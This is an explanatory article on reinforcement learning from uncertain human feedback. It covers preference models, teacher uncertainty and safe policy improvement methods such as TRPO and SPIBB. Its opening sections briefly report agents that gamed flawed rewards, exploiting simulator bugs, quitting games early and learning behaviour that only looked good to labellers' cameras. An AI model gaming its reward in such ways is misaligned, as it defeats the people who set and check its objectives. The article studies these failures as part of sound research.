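# Learning from uncertain human feedback in reinforcement learning

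## Policies, rewards and a teacher who may be unsure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that produces the rewards. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, so the rewards have to come from people who watch the agent and judge what it does. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has played a large part in training language models.

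Human feedback can be weak evidence of what people want. The person training a robot may be tired, may have answered only a few questions, or may not know which action is best. An agent that changes its behaviour a lot based on such evidence can end up performing worse than before. Some research in safe reinforcement learning studies how much an agent should change its behaviour when the evidence is weak.

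### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. For a robot that carries a cup across a kitchen, the state might be the positions of the arm, the cup and the table, and an action might be a small arm movement. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

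A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: for every state, it gives each action a probability. When the agent follows a policy from start to finish it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps after the start adds 0.81 to the return. Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The usual aim is to maximise the expected return, J(π), the average over those runs.

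Some problems have only one step. For example, a language model receives a prompt (the state), writes a response (the action), and the episode ends. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that RLHF for language models traditionally works this way, and that reward and return are then the same number.

People often have a policy in use that they already trust, such as a robot's existing controller or a language model before further training. This is the baseline policy, or the reference policy in work on language models. A policy update is the change from the current policy to a new one. At a minimum, the new policy's expected return should not be lower than the baseline's.

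### What a teacher can tell the agent

Hand-written rewards go wrong in well-known ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. In each case the agent maximised its reward, but the reward did not describe the task.

RLHF assumes a true reward, which assigns a number to each state and action according to what the teacher wants. Nobody observes this reward, so the learning system fits a function, called the reward model, to the teacher's feedback and then trains the policy on its outputs. The teacher can be one person beside a robot or a large group of paid labellers.

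In the simplest form of feedback, a trainer calls a single action good or bad, or gives no response. Early methods used this feedback as the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an algorithm from 2011 that counted praise as +0.5, criticism as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent, but its policies got worse when the trainer was not. Counting silence as 0 is a guess, because a trainer who gives no response may be confused or may think the action neither good nor bad, according to He, Chen and An (2020) in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*.

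In a pairwise preference, the teacher sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find this easier than giving ratings, and that comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency. But each answer provides little information. Some interfaces also let the teacher call the two options equal, or refuse to compare them.

A correction changes what the agent did. The teacher might watch the robot carry the cup over a laptop and then redraw the path to go around the laptop. The learning system then has both the original and the improved path, and it can treat the pair as a preference for the improved one. If the teacher instead pushes the arm aside while it moves, the system can only estimate what the agent would have gone on to do.

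In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. A demonstration holds far more information than a comparison, but the teacher must be able to do the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Many different reward functions can also explain the same demonstration. Designers therefore often combine several forms of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses the three forms in its title to train a robot, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) builds reward models for six types.

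### From preferences to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

None of these signals is itself a measurement of the true reward. To get from one to the other, the learning system needs a teacher model, which is an assumed probability of each kind of feedback, given the true reward or the best action. For pairwise preferences the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons. If r(y) and r(z) are the rewards of two options, then

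P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The teacher picks the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. When the two rewards are equal, the teacher picks y half the time. If y's reward is higher by 1, the teacher picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to suppose that the teacher perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit a reward model, the learning system searches for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. For example, if a teacher picks y over z in 73 of 100 trials, the best estimate of r(y) − r(z) is about 1.

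The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, and this has a consequence. Add the same constant c to every reward, and the difference becomes

(r(y) + c) − (r(z) + c) = r(y) − r(z)

so every preference keeps the probability it had. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same answers as rewards of 102 and 101, and no quantity of comparisons can tell them apart. For a choice among actions this does no harm, since the ranking stays the same. It does mean that a reward of zero has no natural meaning: comparisons can show that y is better than z, but they cannot show whether y is good or merely less bad. (For trajectories of several steps the constant cancels only if both have the same length, because a longer trajectory collects it more often.)

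Many versions of the model multiply the reward difference by a rationality coefficient β. A teacher with a high β almost always picks the better option, and one with β = 0 answers at random. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether the teacher is unreliable or is reliable but sees little difference between the options. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards.

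### Three sources of teacher uncertainty

Environmental uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about the next state and measured reward that follow an action. Teacher uncertainty is uncertainty about how the feedback relates to the true reward, and it would remain even if the agent could predict every consequence of its actions. Teacher uncertainty has three sources, and more data affects each of them differently.

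Random inconsistency is a teacher's tendency to answer the same question differently on different occasions. Its size in practice is hard to estimate because most published figures measure agreement between people. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a text summarization project in which researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and an instruction-following project in which screened labellers also agreed about 73% of the time. The disagreement presumably includes both noise and real differences of opinion, which the percentages do not separate.

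If the teacher model describes the noise correctly, the noise averages out of the estimated reward as data accumulates, although each new answer remains as hard to predict as the last. If a teacher picks y 73% of the time, 100 answers give an estimated reward difference of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23, and 10,000 answers reduce the standard error to about 0.02. Moderate noise even helps, because how often the teacher picks the worse option shows how far apart the two options are, while a perfectly reliable teacher would pick y every time and reveal only their order.

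Too little feedback is the most straightforward source of uncertainty. With few answers, many different reward functions fit the data about equally well, and the learning system cannot tell which is right. This uncertainty is called epistemic, meaning that more answers can reduce it. To measure it, designers commonly train several reward models on the same feedback and check how much their estimates differ. The robot in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* has three such models and needs more feedback where they disagree. The new feedback has to be relevant, though. A thousand comparisons between two familiar actions may not reduce uncertainty about a third that the teacher has never seen.

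A false teacher model, which statisticians call misspecification, is the most troublesome source of error because more data of the same kind may not reduce it at all. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent that learned behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle. Suppose that two actions in such a task are equally good, but one looks better on camera and the labellers pick it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated difference is 1. After 10,000 answers the standard error is about 0.02, yet the true difference is 0. A true difference of 1 would produce the same answers, so the mistake can't be detected from them, though answers based on a second camera angle might reveal it.

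Researchers have found several such false assumptions. A common one is that praise and criticism depend only on the behaviour the trainer wants to teach. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed experimentally that this feedback also depends on the learner's current policy. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* considers teachers who misunderstand what a robot can do. A system that assumes they understand the robot's abilities may infer the wrong wishes from their feedback.

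Whether a teacher's error counts as noise or makes the teacher model false depends on what the designer has assumed. In a poker example from He and colleagues, a poor play sometimes wins a large pot, and a trainer who is unsure of the best play may well praise it. A learner can treat this praise as noise if its teacher model gives some probability to praise for an action close to the best, but will misinterpret it if the model assumes that praise follows only the best action.

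### Three ways to limit an update

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that maximising the expected value of the estimated reward is not enough when its variance is large. Designers can instead limit an update in three main ways.

Keeping the new policy near the baseline limits the damage that errors in the reward model can do. In language models, this usually means adding a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

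Researchers can score policies pessimistically by using a low estimate of each policy's value and reducing it more when there is less evidence. A policy whose high score is based on little evidence then loses some or all of its lead.

A new policy can be tested on held-out data before it is accepted. If it fails, the baseline stays in place.

Chittepu and colleagues combine all three in one method. The earliest such limits were for agents whose recorded reward was assumed to be correct, and some came with mathematical guarantees of policy improvement.

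### An example with three actions

The following numbers are invented. An agent faces a single decision with three possible actions, so reward and return coincide. Action A is current practice, and always choosing A is the baseline policy. A reward model fitted to a teacher's feedback gives these estimates:

| Action | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A (current practice) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
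| B | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The standard deviation describes how uncertain the estimate is, not how much an action's results vary from one occasion to the next.

Such figures could arise if the teacher compared each action with a fourth option whose reward is fixed at zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reaching a standard deviation of 0.05 would take about 1,700 comparisons each for A and B, and reaching 0.40 for C would take about 30.

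If the errors are independent and normally distributed, B has about an 8% chance of being worse than A, and C about a 23% chance. C also has about a 69% chance of being better than B. These percentages depend on the teacher model being correct. If it is wrong, the standard deviations leave out part of the error, and that part may be as large for the well-studied actions A and B as for C.

Finally, suppose the agent cannot ask the teacher anything more before it acts. Should it move towards B, move towards C, or stay with A?

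## Limiting policy updates when the environment is uncertain, 2002 to 2019

Whether the agent in the example should move to B or C depends on how much change its estimates can justify. Two early methods for deciding this, conservative policy iteration and trust region policy optimization, guard against errors in calculating an update and let the agent collect new experience whenever it needs more. Three later methods, high-confidence policy improvement, robust baseline regret and baseline bootstrapping, work from a fixed set of records, which may contain too little data to predict what a rarely tried action would do.

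### Conservative policy iteration

The policy iteration algorithm alternates between two steps. The agent first estimates the value of every action under its current policy, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. It then switches to the highest-value action in every state. The switch never makes the policy worse if the values are exact, but in large problems they are approximations, so it can.

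Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a formula for how much harm. They multiply every return by 1 − γ, so that with rewards between 0 and 1 the returns also lie between 0 and 1. If the estimated values are wrong by at most ε, the expected return can fall by as much as

2γε / (1 − γ)

The formula gives 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, it gives 1.98, which is more than the whole range of returns, so it no longer rules anything out.

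Conservative policy iteration takes only part of the step. If π is the current policy and π′ is the one that policy iteration would switch to, the new policy is a mixture:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s)

With α = 0.1, the agent acts as before nine times out of ten and follows π′ the tenth time.

How large α can safely be depends on the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the value of simply following π. Let g be the average advantage of the actions that π′ chooses, taken over the states the agent visits under π. Let M be the size of the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

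J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) · (g − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

The gain from g grows in proportion to α, while the penalty, once multiplied out, grows roughly with α². The penalty is needed because g covers only the states that the agent visits under the old policy. When the agent departs from that policy, it may reach other states, where π′ may choose badly. If α is small, such departures are rare and the gain outweighs the penalty.

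When the largest possible reward is 1, setting α to (1 − γ)g/4 guarantees an improvement of at least g²/8. For γ = 0.9 and g = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the agent follows π′ on average only once in 400 steps, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. Because returns cannot exceed 1, at most 800 updates of this size can occur, however many states the environment has.

The agent has to measure g well, including in states it rarely reaches. Kakade and Langford therefore let it start from a distribution of states that the designer chooses, and J in their bound is the expected return from that distribution. They give the example of a corridor of 50 states in which two actions lead left and one leads right, towards the goal. An agent that acts at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no evidence of which direction is better.

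The agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it can sample from them as often as it likes, unlike the agent with three actions, which cannot ask again. The three-action example has only one step, so γ can be set to 0. The penalty then vanishes and the best choice is α = 1. If the agent treats its estimates as accurate, it switches entirely to C, whose score of 0.80 has the least evidence behind it. Mixing policies limits the harm from a bad choice that leads to unfamiliar states later, but it cannot make up for missing data about C.

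Even where the guarantee applies, it requires a lot of data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tried the method on a grid of 16 squares and found that it made no changes within the 1,400 trajectories they plotted. They add that Kakade and Langford meant the analysis to explain how the algorithm scales, not to provide a practical guarantee of safety. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019), in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, note that researchers had rarely implemented the method, and never with neural networks. They implemented it with neural networks and mixing rates that adapt during training, then tested it on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that the guarantees still cover only problems small enough for a table of values, or nearly so, while practitioners use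 neural networks and other approximations. It proposes two algorithms that aim to restore the guarantees for any type of approximation.

### Trust region policy optimization

Mixing is awkward with neural networks because, in general, no single network of the same design can exactly represent the average of two networks' action probabilities. The agent would have to store every policy it had mixed in. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) extends the bound from mixtures to any two stochastic policies, replacing α with a measure of how far apart the policies are.

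Their practical measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single state it is

KL(old, new) = Σ old(a) · log(old(a) / new(a))

where the sum runs over all actions. It is 0 when the two policies agree. If the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 50% and 50%, and the new one with 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01.

Let L(π_new) be an estimate of the new policy's return that assumes the agent keeps visiting the same states as before. This assumption is false, but the error is small when the policies are similar. Schulman and colleagues prove that

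J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · D, where C = 4γM / (1 − γ)²

D is the largest KL divergence in any state, and M is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If the new policy is identical to the old one, D is 0 and the right-hand side equals the old policy's return. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side above this value must therefore have a higher true return. An agent that knows the advantages exactly and maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse.

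The penalty in this bound is so large that an agent that obeyed the bound would hardly change its policy. If γ = 0.99, M = 1 and rewards are between 0 and 1, then C is 39,600, and the penalty for a divergence of 0.01 is 396. That is almost four times the maximum return, which is 100 because Schulman and colleagues don't rescale returns.

Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and they set this limit to 0.01 in all their experiments. The region within the limit is the trust region. They apply the limit to the average divergence over states, since checking every state is impractical, and they estimate the advantages from sampled trajectories. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out the error in these estimates. The proof of steady improvement thus applies only to the ideal algorithm, while the practical one "tends to give monotonic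 improvement". *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) supplied part of the missing justification by proving that a step within the trust region can lower the return only by an amount that depends on the limit.

The main experiments used three simulated robots, a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker, with five runs of each algorithm. Trust region policy optimization learned to move all three forward. An otherwise similar algorithm with a fixed penalty in place of the limit did well on the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. The team also tested two versions of their method on seven Atari games, using screen images as input and running each version once per game. Both scored 20.9 on Pong, against 20.0 for an earlier method called deep Q-learning. On Breakout the better version scored 34.2, against 168 for deep Q-learning. Schulman and colleagues thought the method's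 main strength was that it could handle such different tasks without redesign.

The trust region's limit does not depend on the amount of evidence, so a limit of 0.01 is the same whether the advantages come from 50 trajectories or 50,000. In the example with three actions, an agent that always chooses A would move about 1% of its probability to C, the most the limit allows. This is reasonable if the agent then tries C once in a hundred attempts and observes the results. Without new experience, however, repeated updates would lead it to always choose C on the same weak evidence.

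Later work accounted for sampling error in the method. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) uses the standard deviation of the sampled returns in deciding whether to accept a step and how large to make the next trust region. The agent still gathers new trajectories as it learns, so a hospital or company that has only past records needs a different kind of guarantee.

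### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh designed their method for such records. The user sets a minimum expected return, usually that of the baseline, and an acceptable probability of error δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then returns a new policy or reports that it found no solution, in which case the baseline stays in use. The probability that it returns a policy whose expected return is below the minimum is at most δ. The uncertainty is about how the environment will respond to the new policy, and a statistical test limits the update.

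The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to search for a promising candidate policy and keeps the rest for testing. Without this split, a bad policy would be more likely to pass. If each of two bad policies has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and a search usually considers far more than two. With the split, the algorithm tests only the one candidate it has already chosen.

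The test data come from the baseline, so the algorithm next has to estimate what the candidate would have earned. It does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the candidate would have produced more often. The weight of a trajectory is

w = Π π_candidate(aₜ|sₜ) / π_baseline(aₜ|sₜ)

where the product runs over its steps. Suppose a trajectory has one step, and that the baseline takes the recorded action 20% of the time and the candidate 60%. The weight is 3, and a return of 0.5 counts as 1.5. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return, as long as the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take.

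The weights can vary widely. If a trajectory has 20 steps and the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the baseline to take each action, its weight is about 3,300. A few such trajectories can dominate the average. The algorithm therefore computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true expected return will exceed with probability 1 − δ, and accepts the candidate only if this bound reaches the minimum.

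Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the lower bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but usually gives a bound that is far too low. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound by assuming that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution, which becomes reasonable with many trajectories. A bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by drawing 2,000 new samples from the data. They tested each method 100,000 times at each sample size on simulated data with occasional very large values, allowing an error rate of 5%. The concentration inequality never made an error. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test and bootstrap offer no strict guarantee, however, and could exceed the allowed rate for some distributions.

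### A worked acceptance decision

The following figures are invented. A baseline has an expected return of 0.50. The weighted held-out returns of a candidate have a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.20. With the t-test, the one-sided 95% lower bound is

lower bound = mean − t · (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of returns and t is a value from Student's distribution that depends on n.

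With 100 returns, t is about 1.66:

0.56 − 1.66 · (0.20 / 10) ≈ 0.527

This is above 0.50, so the algorithm accepts the candidate. With 20 returns, t is about 1.73:

0.56 − 1.73 · (0.20 / 4.47) ≈ 0.483

This is below 0.50, so the baseline stays in place.

The mean is the same in both cases, and the best guess is still that the candidate is better by 0.06. The test rejects the candidate only because 20 returns are too few to show that improvement at this confidence level. With these figures, at least 32 would be needed. If the true improvement is 0.06 and the returns are roughly normal, a test with 20 returns will reject the better policy nearly two times in three. The calculation also treats the baseline's 0.50 as exact, but in practice this number is often an estimate too, and an error in it changes the threshold the candidate has to meet.

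Thomas and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small grid, a marketing task based on data from a large company, and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They allowed an error rate of 5%. On Mountain Car, the algorithm with the concentration inequality found a safe improvement with 900 trajectories. They reduced this to 400 by restricting the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. The mixing formula is the same as in conservative policy iteration, but here it is meant to keep the search from fitting noise in a small training set. With 5,000 trajectories, all three types of bound led to an optimal policy.

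They also ran the procedure repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect more data. With the bootstrap, this produced an improvement from as few as 50 trajectories. The procedure never accepted a bad policy on the grid or the marketing task, and did so less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car. But the theoretical guarantee is weaker for repeated use, because it applies to each round separately. The probability of at least one error over k rounds can reach kδ, which is 100% for 20 rounds at δ = 5%. The paper gives 2δ for any number of rounds, apparently a misprint. The version in the experiments also reused old test data, so its strict guarantee no longer held after the first change of policy.

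### Robust baseline regret

An acceptance test either replaces the whole policy or leaves all of it in place. If a company has plenty of data about its regular customers and very little about new ones, a new policy might clearly improve the treatment of regular customers and still fail the test because of how it treats new ones. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proposes a method that can change the policy in some states and keep the baseline elsewhere.

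Their method builds a model of the environment from the data. For every state and action, the model has an estimated probability for each next state, together with a limit on how wrong these probabilities might be. The limit is on the sum of the absolute errors, and with probability 1 − δ it is at most

e(s, a) = √( (2 / n(s, a)) · log( |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

where n(s, a) is the number of observations and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The true environment is then one of the many models that lie within these limits. Petrik and colleagues take the reward function as known, and regard the extension to estimated rewards as straightforward.

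The limits shrink slowly. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error limit of 0.1 only after about 5,000 observations of a single state and action. With 12 or fewer, the limit is above 2, the largest possible error.

A common way to use such a model is to compare the new policy's return under the worst model with the baseline's return under the best one. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this method rejects a better policy. In one state, the environment is well understood, and the new policy takes a better action that adds 1 to the return. In another state, the outcome is highly uncertain, but both policies act in the same way. The baseline's total return is either −10 or +10, and the new policy's is either −9 or +11. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but it is rejected because its worst return, −9, is lower than the baseline's best, +10.

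Robust baseline regret avoids this by comparing both policies under the same model. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over ξ of ( J(π, ξ) − J(π_baseline, ξ) )

where ξ runs over all models within the error limits. In other words, it chooses the policy whose improvement is largest in the worst case. The baseline itself always scores 0, so the solution can never score less than 0. If the true environment is among the models considered, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

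The solution may have to choose actions at random. In another of their examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under one possible model and by 0 under the other, and a second action does the reverse. Either action alone has a worst-case improvement of 0. Choosing each half the time improves the return by 0.5 under both models.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. The same model determines the returns of both the new policy and the baseline, so a change that lowers one may also lower the other, and the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in other states. The proof translates a well-known hard problem, deciding whether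 some set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into a search for such a model.

Their practical algorithm assumes that the estimated transition probabilities are exact for the actions the baseline takes, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. This assumption is plausible when the data comes from running the baseline, because the baseline's actions will appear most often. The strict guarantee no longer holds if the estimates are wrong.

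The experiments consisted of 40 runs on a grid that represents customers of an online system and 5 runs on a battery that buys and sells energy. The algorithm did best when data were scarce, because it relied on the baseline in states where the model was poor. On the grid, when there were few samples, a policy that was optimal for the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline.

### Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping

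*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017; conference version 2019) keeps the idea of falling back on the baseline but replaces the hard optimization with a simple count, in a method called SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means borrowing from the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap.

They criticized the earlier approximate algorithm for assuming that the estimated model has no error for the baseline's actions. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action, as it did in all their experiments, the agent treats the whole estimated model as correct.

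SPIBB also starts with a fixed dataset and a model estimated from it. Both the transition probabilities and the average recorded rewards are uncertain. The designer sets a threshold N, and the algorithm copies the baseline policy's probability for every state-action pair that appears fewer than N times in the data. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. It then estimates the values under this new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing.

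Here is an invented example for one state, with a threshold of 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times seen | Estimated value | Greedy policy | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 52 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.3 | 31 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.1 | 11 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.1 | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy always moves left, because six lucky attempts gave that action the highest estimate. SPIBB keeps the probability of moving left at 0.1 and assigns the other 0.9 to moving right. A second version of the algorithm, which lacks the first version's proof of safety, treats the copied probability as a maximum. If the six attempts had gone badly, it could reduce the probability of moving left to 0, while the first version would keep it at 0.1.

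The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N) · log( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

V is the largest possible size of the return, and the estimated improvement is the difference between the two policies' returns in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in that model. If the estimated improvement is larger than this allowance, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline with high probability. Earlier theory had a similar bound, but it used the count of the least-observed state-action pair in the data, which is often 0 or 1, whereas SPIBB uses N, which the designer can choose.

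For realistic thresholds, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. In a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of N = 10 gives an allowance of about 181, even though returns are at most 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. At small thresholds, the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments.

Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials on such a grid. The agent moved in the intended direction 75% of the time and had to reach the opposite corner. The baseline scored 0.4 and an optimal policy 0.6. The researchers measured both the average score and the average of the worst 1% of trials, since an algorithm can do well on average and still occasionally produce a terrible policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst results were very poor, sometimes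 even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even these datasets contained only one or two examples of them, and the agent's estimates from those examples were wrong. The second version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of trials. The first was almost as good, with slight failures when N was low and the data contained only 10 trajectories.

A cautious method can also fail. One of the competing algorithms maximised the return under the worst plausible model, without comparing that return with the baseline's. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

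SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with 50 states, poor baselines were easy to improve on, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better than SPIBB because SPIBB copied too much from the baseline when data were scarce. With very good baselines, only SPIBB remained safe in the worst 1% of trials. The theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors but was not completely safe with low thresholds and 20 trajectories or fewer.

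In large environments an agent may never see the same state twice, so simple counts do not work. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted each visit to a similar state as a partial observation and combined SPIBB with a neural network. Over 300 runs, the network without SPIBB was worse than the baseline on average. With SPIBB, the average improved on the baseline for thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs also improved on it for thresholds of 8 or more. No proof covers this version, and its safety depends on whether the states the designer treats as similar are in fact similar.

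SPIBB and the acceptance test also differ in how they scale to long tasks. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount of data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If V stays fixed, SPIBB's allowance for error grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead the agent plans. However, SPIBB's proof requires a finite number of states, which importance sampling does not.

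### Softer limits and unknown baselines

A fixed threshold treats 9 observations and 10 observations very differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) · |π_new(a|s) − π_baseline(a|s)| ≤ b

where e(s, a) is the error limit for each action and b is a budget that the designer sets. The agent can make large changes to well-observed actions and small changes to others. In experiments that used a threshold of 10 for SPIBB, the soft version improved both safety and average performance, although its theoretical guarantee is looser.

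Both versions require the baseline's action probabilities, which may not be recorded. Medical records, for example, show what doctors did but not how likely they were to do it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates these probabilities from the data. If doctors faced a certain state 40 times and chose a treatment 10 of those times, its estimated probability in that state is 0.25. For a state that never appears in the data, the method gives every action the same probability.

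They prove that the guarantee survives with an additional allowance. The possible shortfall ζ increases by

(2R / (1 − γ)) · √( (3 · |S| · |A| + 4 · log(1/δ′)) / (2T) )

where R is the largest possible size of a reward and T is the number of trajectories. The probability of error rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a second error probability that the designer can choose. With 100 times as many trajectories, the extra term becomes 10 times smaller. Simão and colleagues tested the method on random environments and on a task with continuous states, and found that it did almost as well as SPIBB with the true baseline.

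## What these methods assume about reward, and what human teachers do

The methods from 2002 to 2019 guard against errors about the environment, but they assume the recorded reward is correct, or at least correct on average. This assumption is reasonable when a sensor supplies the reward. When a person supplies it, the guarantees depend on six further assumptions about how people give rewards. Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from small studies in which volunteers trained a simulated agent.

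### Reward arrives whenever the agent acts

SPIBB averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, so it needs a reward at every step. Conservative policy iteration and trust region policy optimization can instead estimate an action's value from the total reward that follows it. High-confidence policy improvement needs only one return per trajectory.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Participants could use the mouse at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that raises the estimated value of an action when a reward follows it. All but one participant taught the robot the task.

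The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what the robot should do next. For 8 people, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the last object the robot had used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf when the robot was facing the shelf. No correct sequence of steps would justify this praise as feedback, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as advice to pick up the object.

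The algorithm credited this advice to whatever the robot had just done. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.3, a full reward would raise the value of a useless previous action from 0 to 0.3. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and in a second user study they found significant improvements on several measures of learning. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) report that criticism also concerns both the past action and what the robot should do next.

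Even feedback about past actions arrives late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took between 6 and 24 actions before a trainer could react to the first.

In other settings, people give a single rating after hundreds of actions. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), studied whether researchers can predict such ratings using off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. Importance sampling is one way to do this. In their first experiment, four patients with Parkinson's disease had implants that stimulated the brain. An agent adjusted the strength of the stimulation every 2 seconds in sessions of more than 10 minutes, making about 300 decisions per session. Each session then received one score. Half of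 the score was the patient's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rest came from tests of hand speed and tremor.

Existing methods can treat this score as a reward for the last step. Importance sampling then multiplies the score by the weights of all 300 steps. If the new policy is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the combined weight is about 2.3 million. If every step had its own reward, the reward at step 10 would be multiplied by only the first ten weights, whose product is about 1.6. Gao and colleagues prove that step-by-step rewards give estimates with no more variance than a single final reward does, provided that the rewards are never negative and are positively correlated with the weights. Methods that learn a value function also do badly when nearly every recorded reward is zero.

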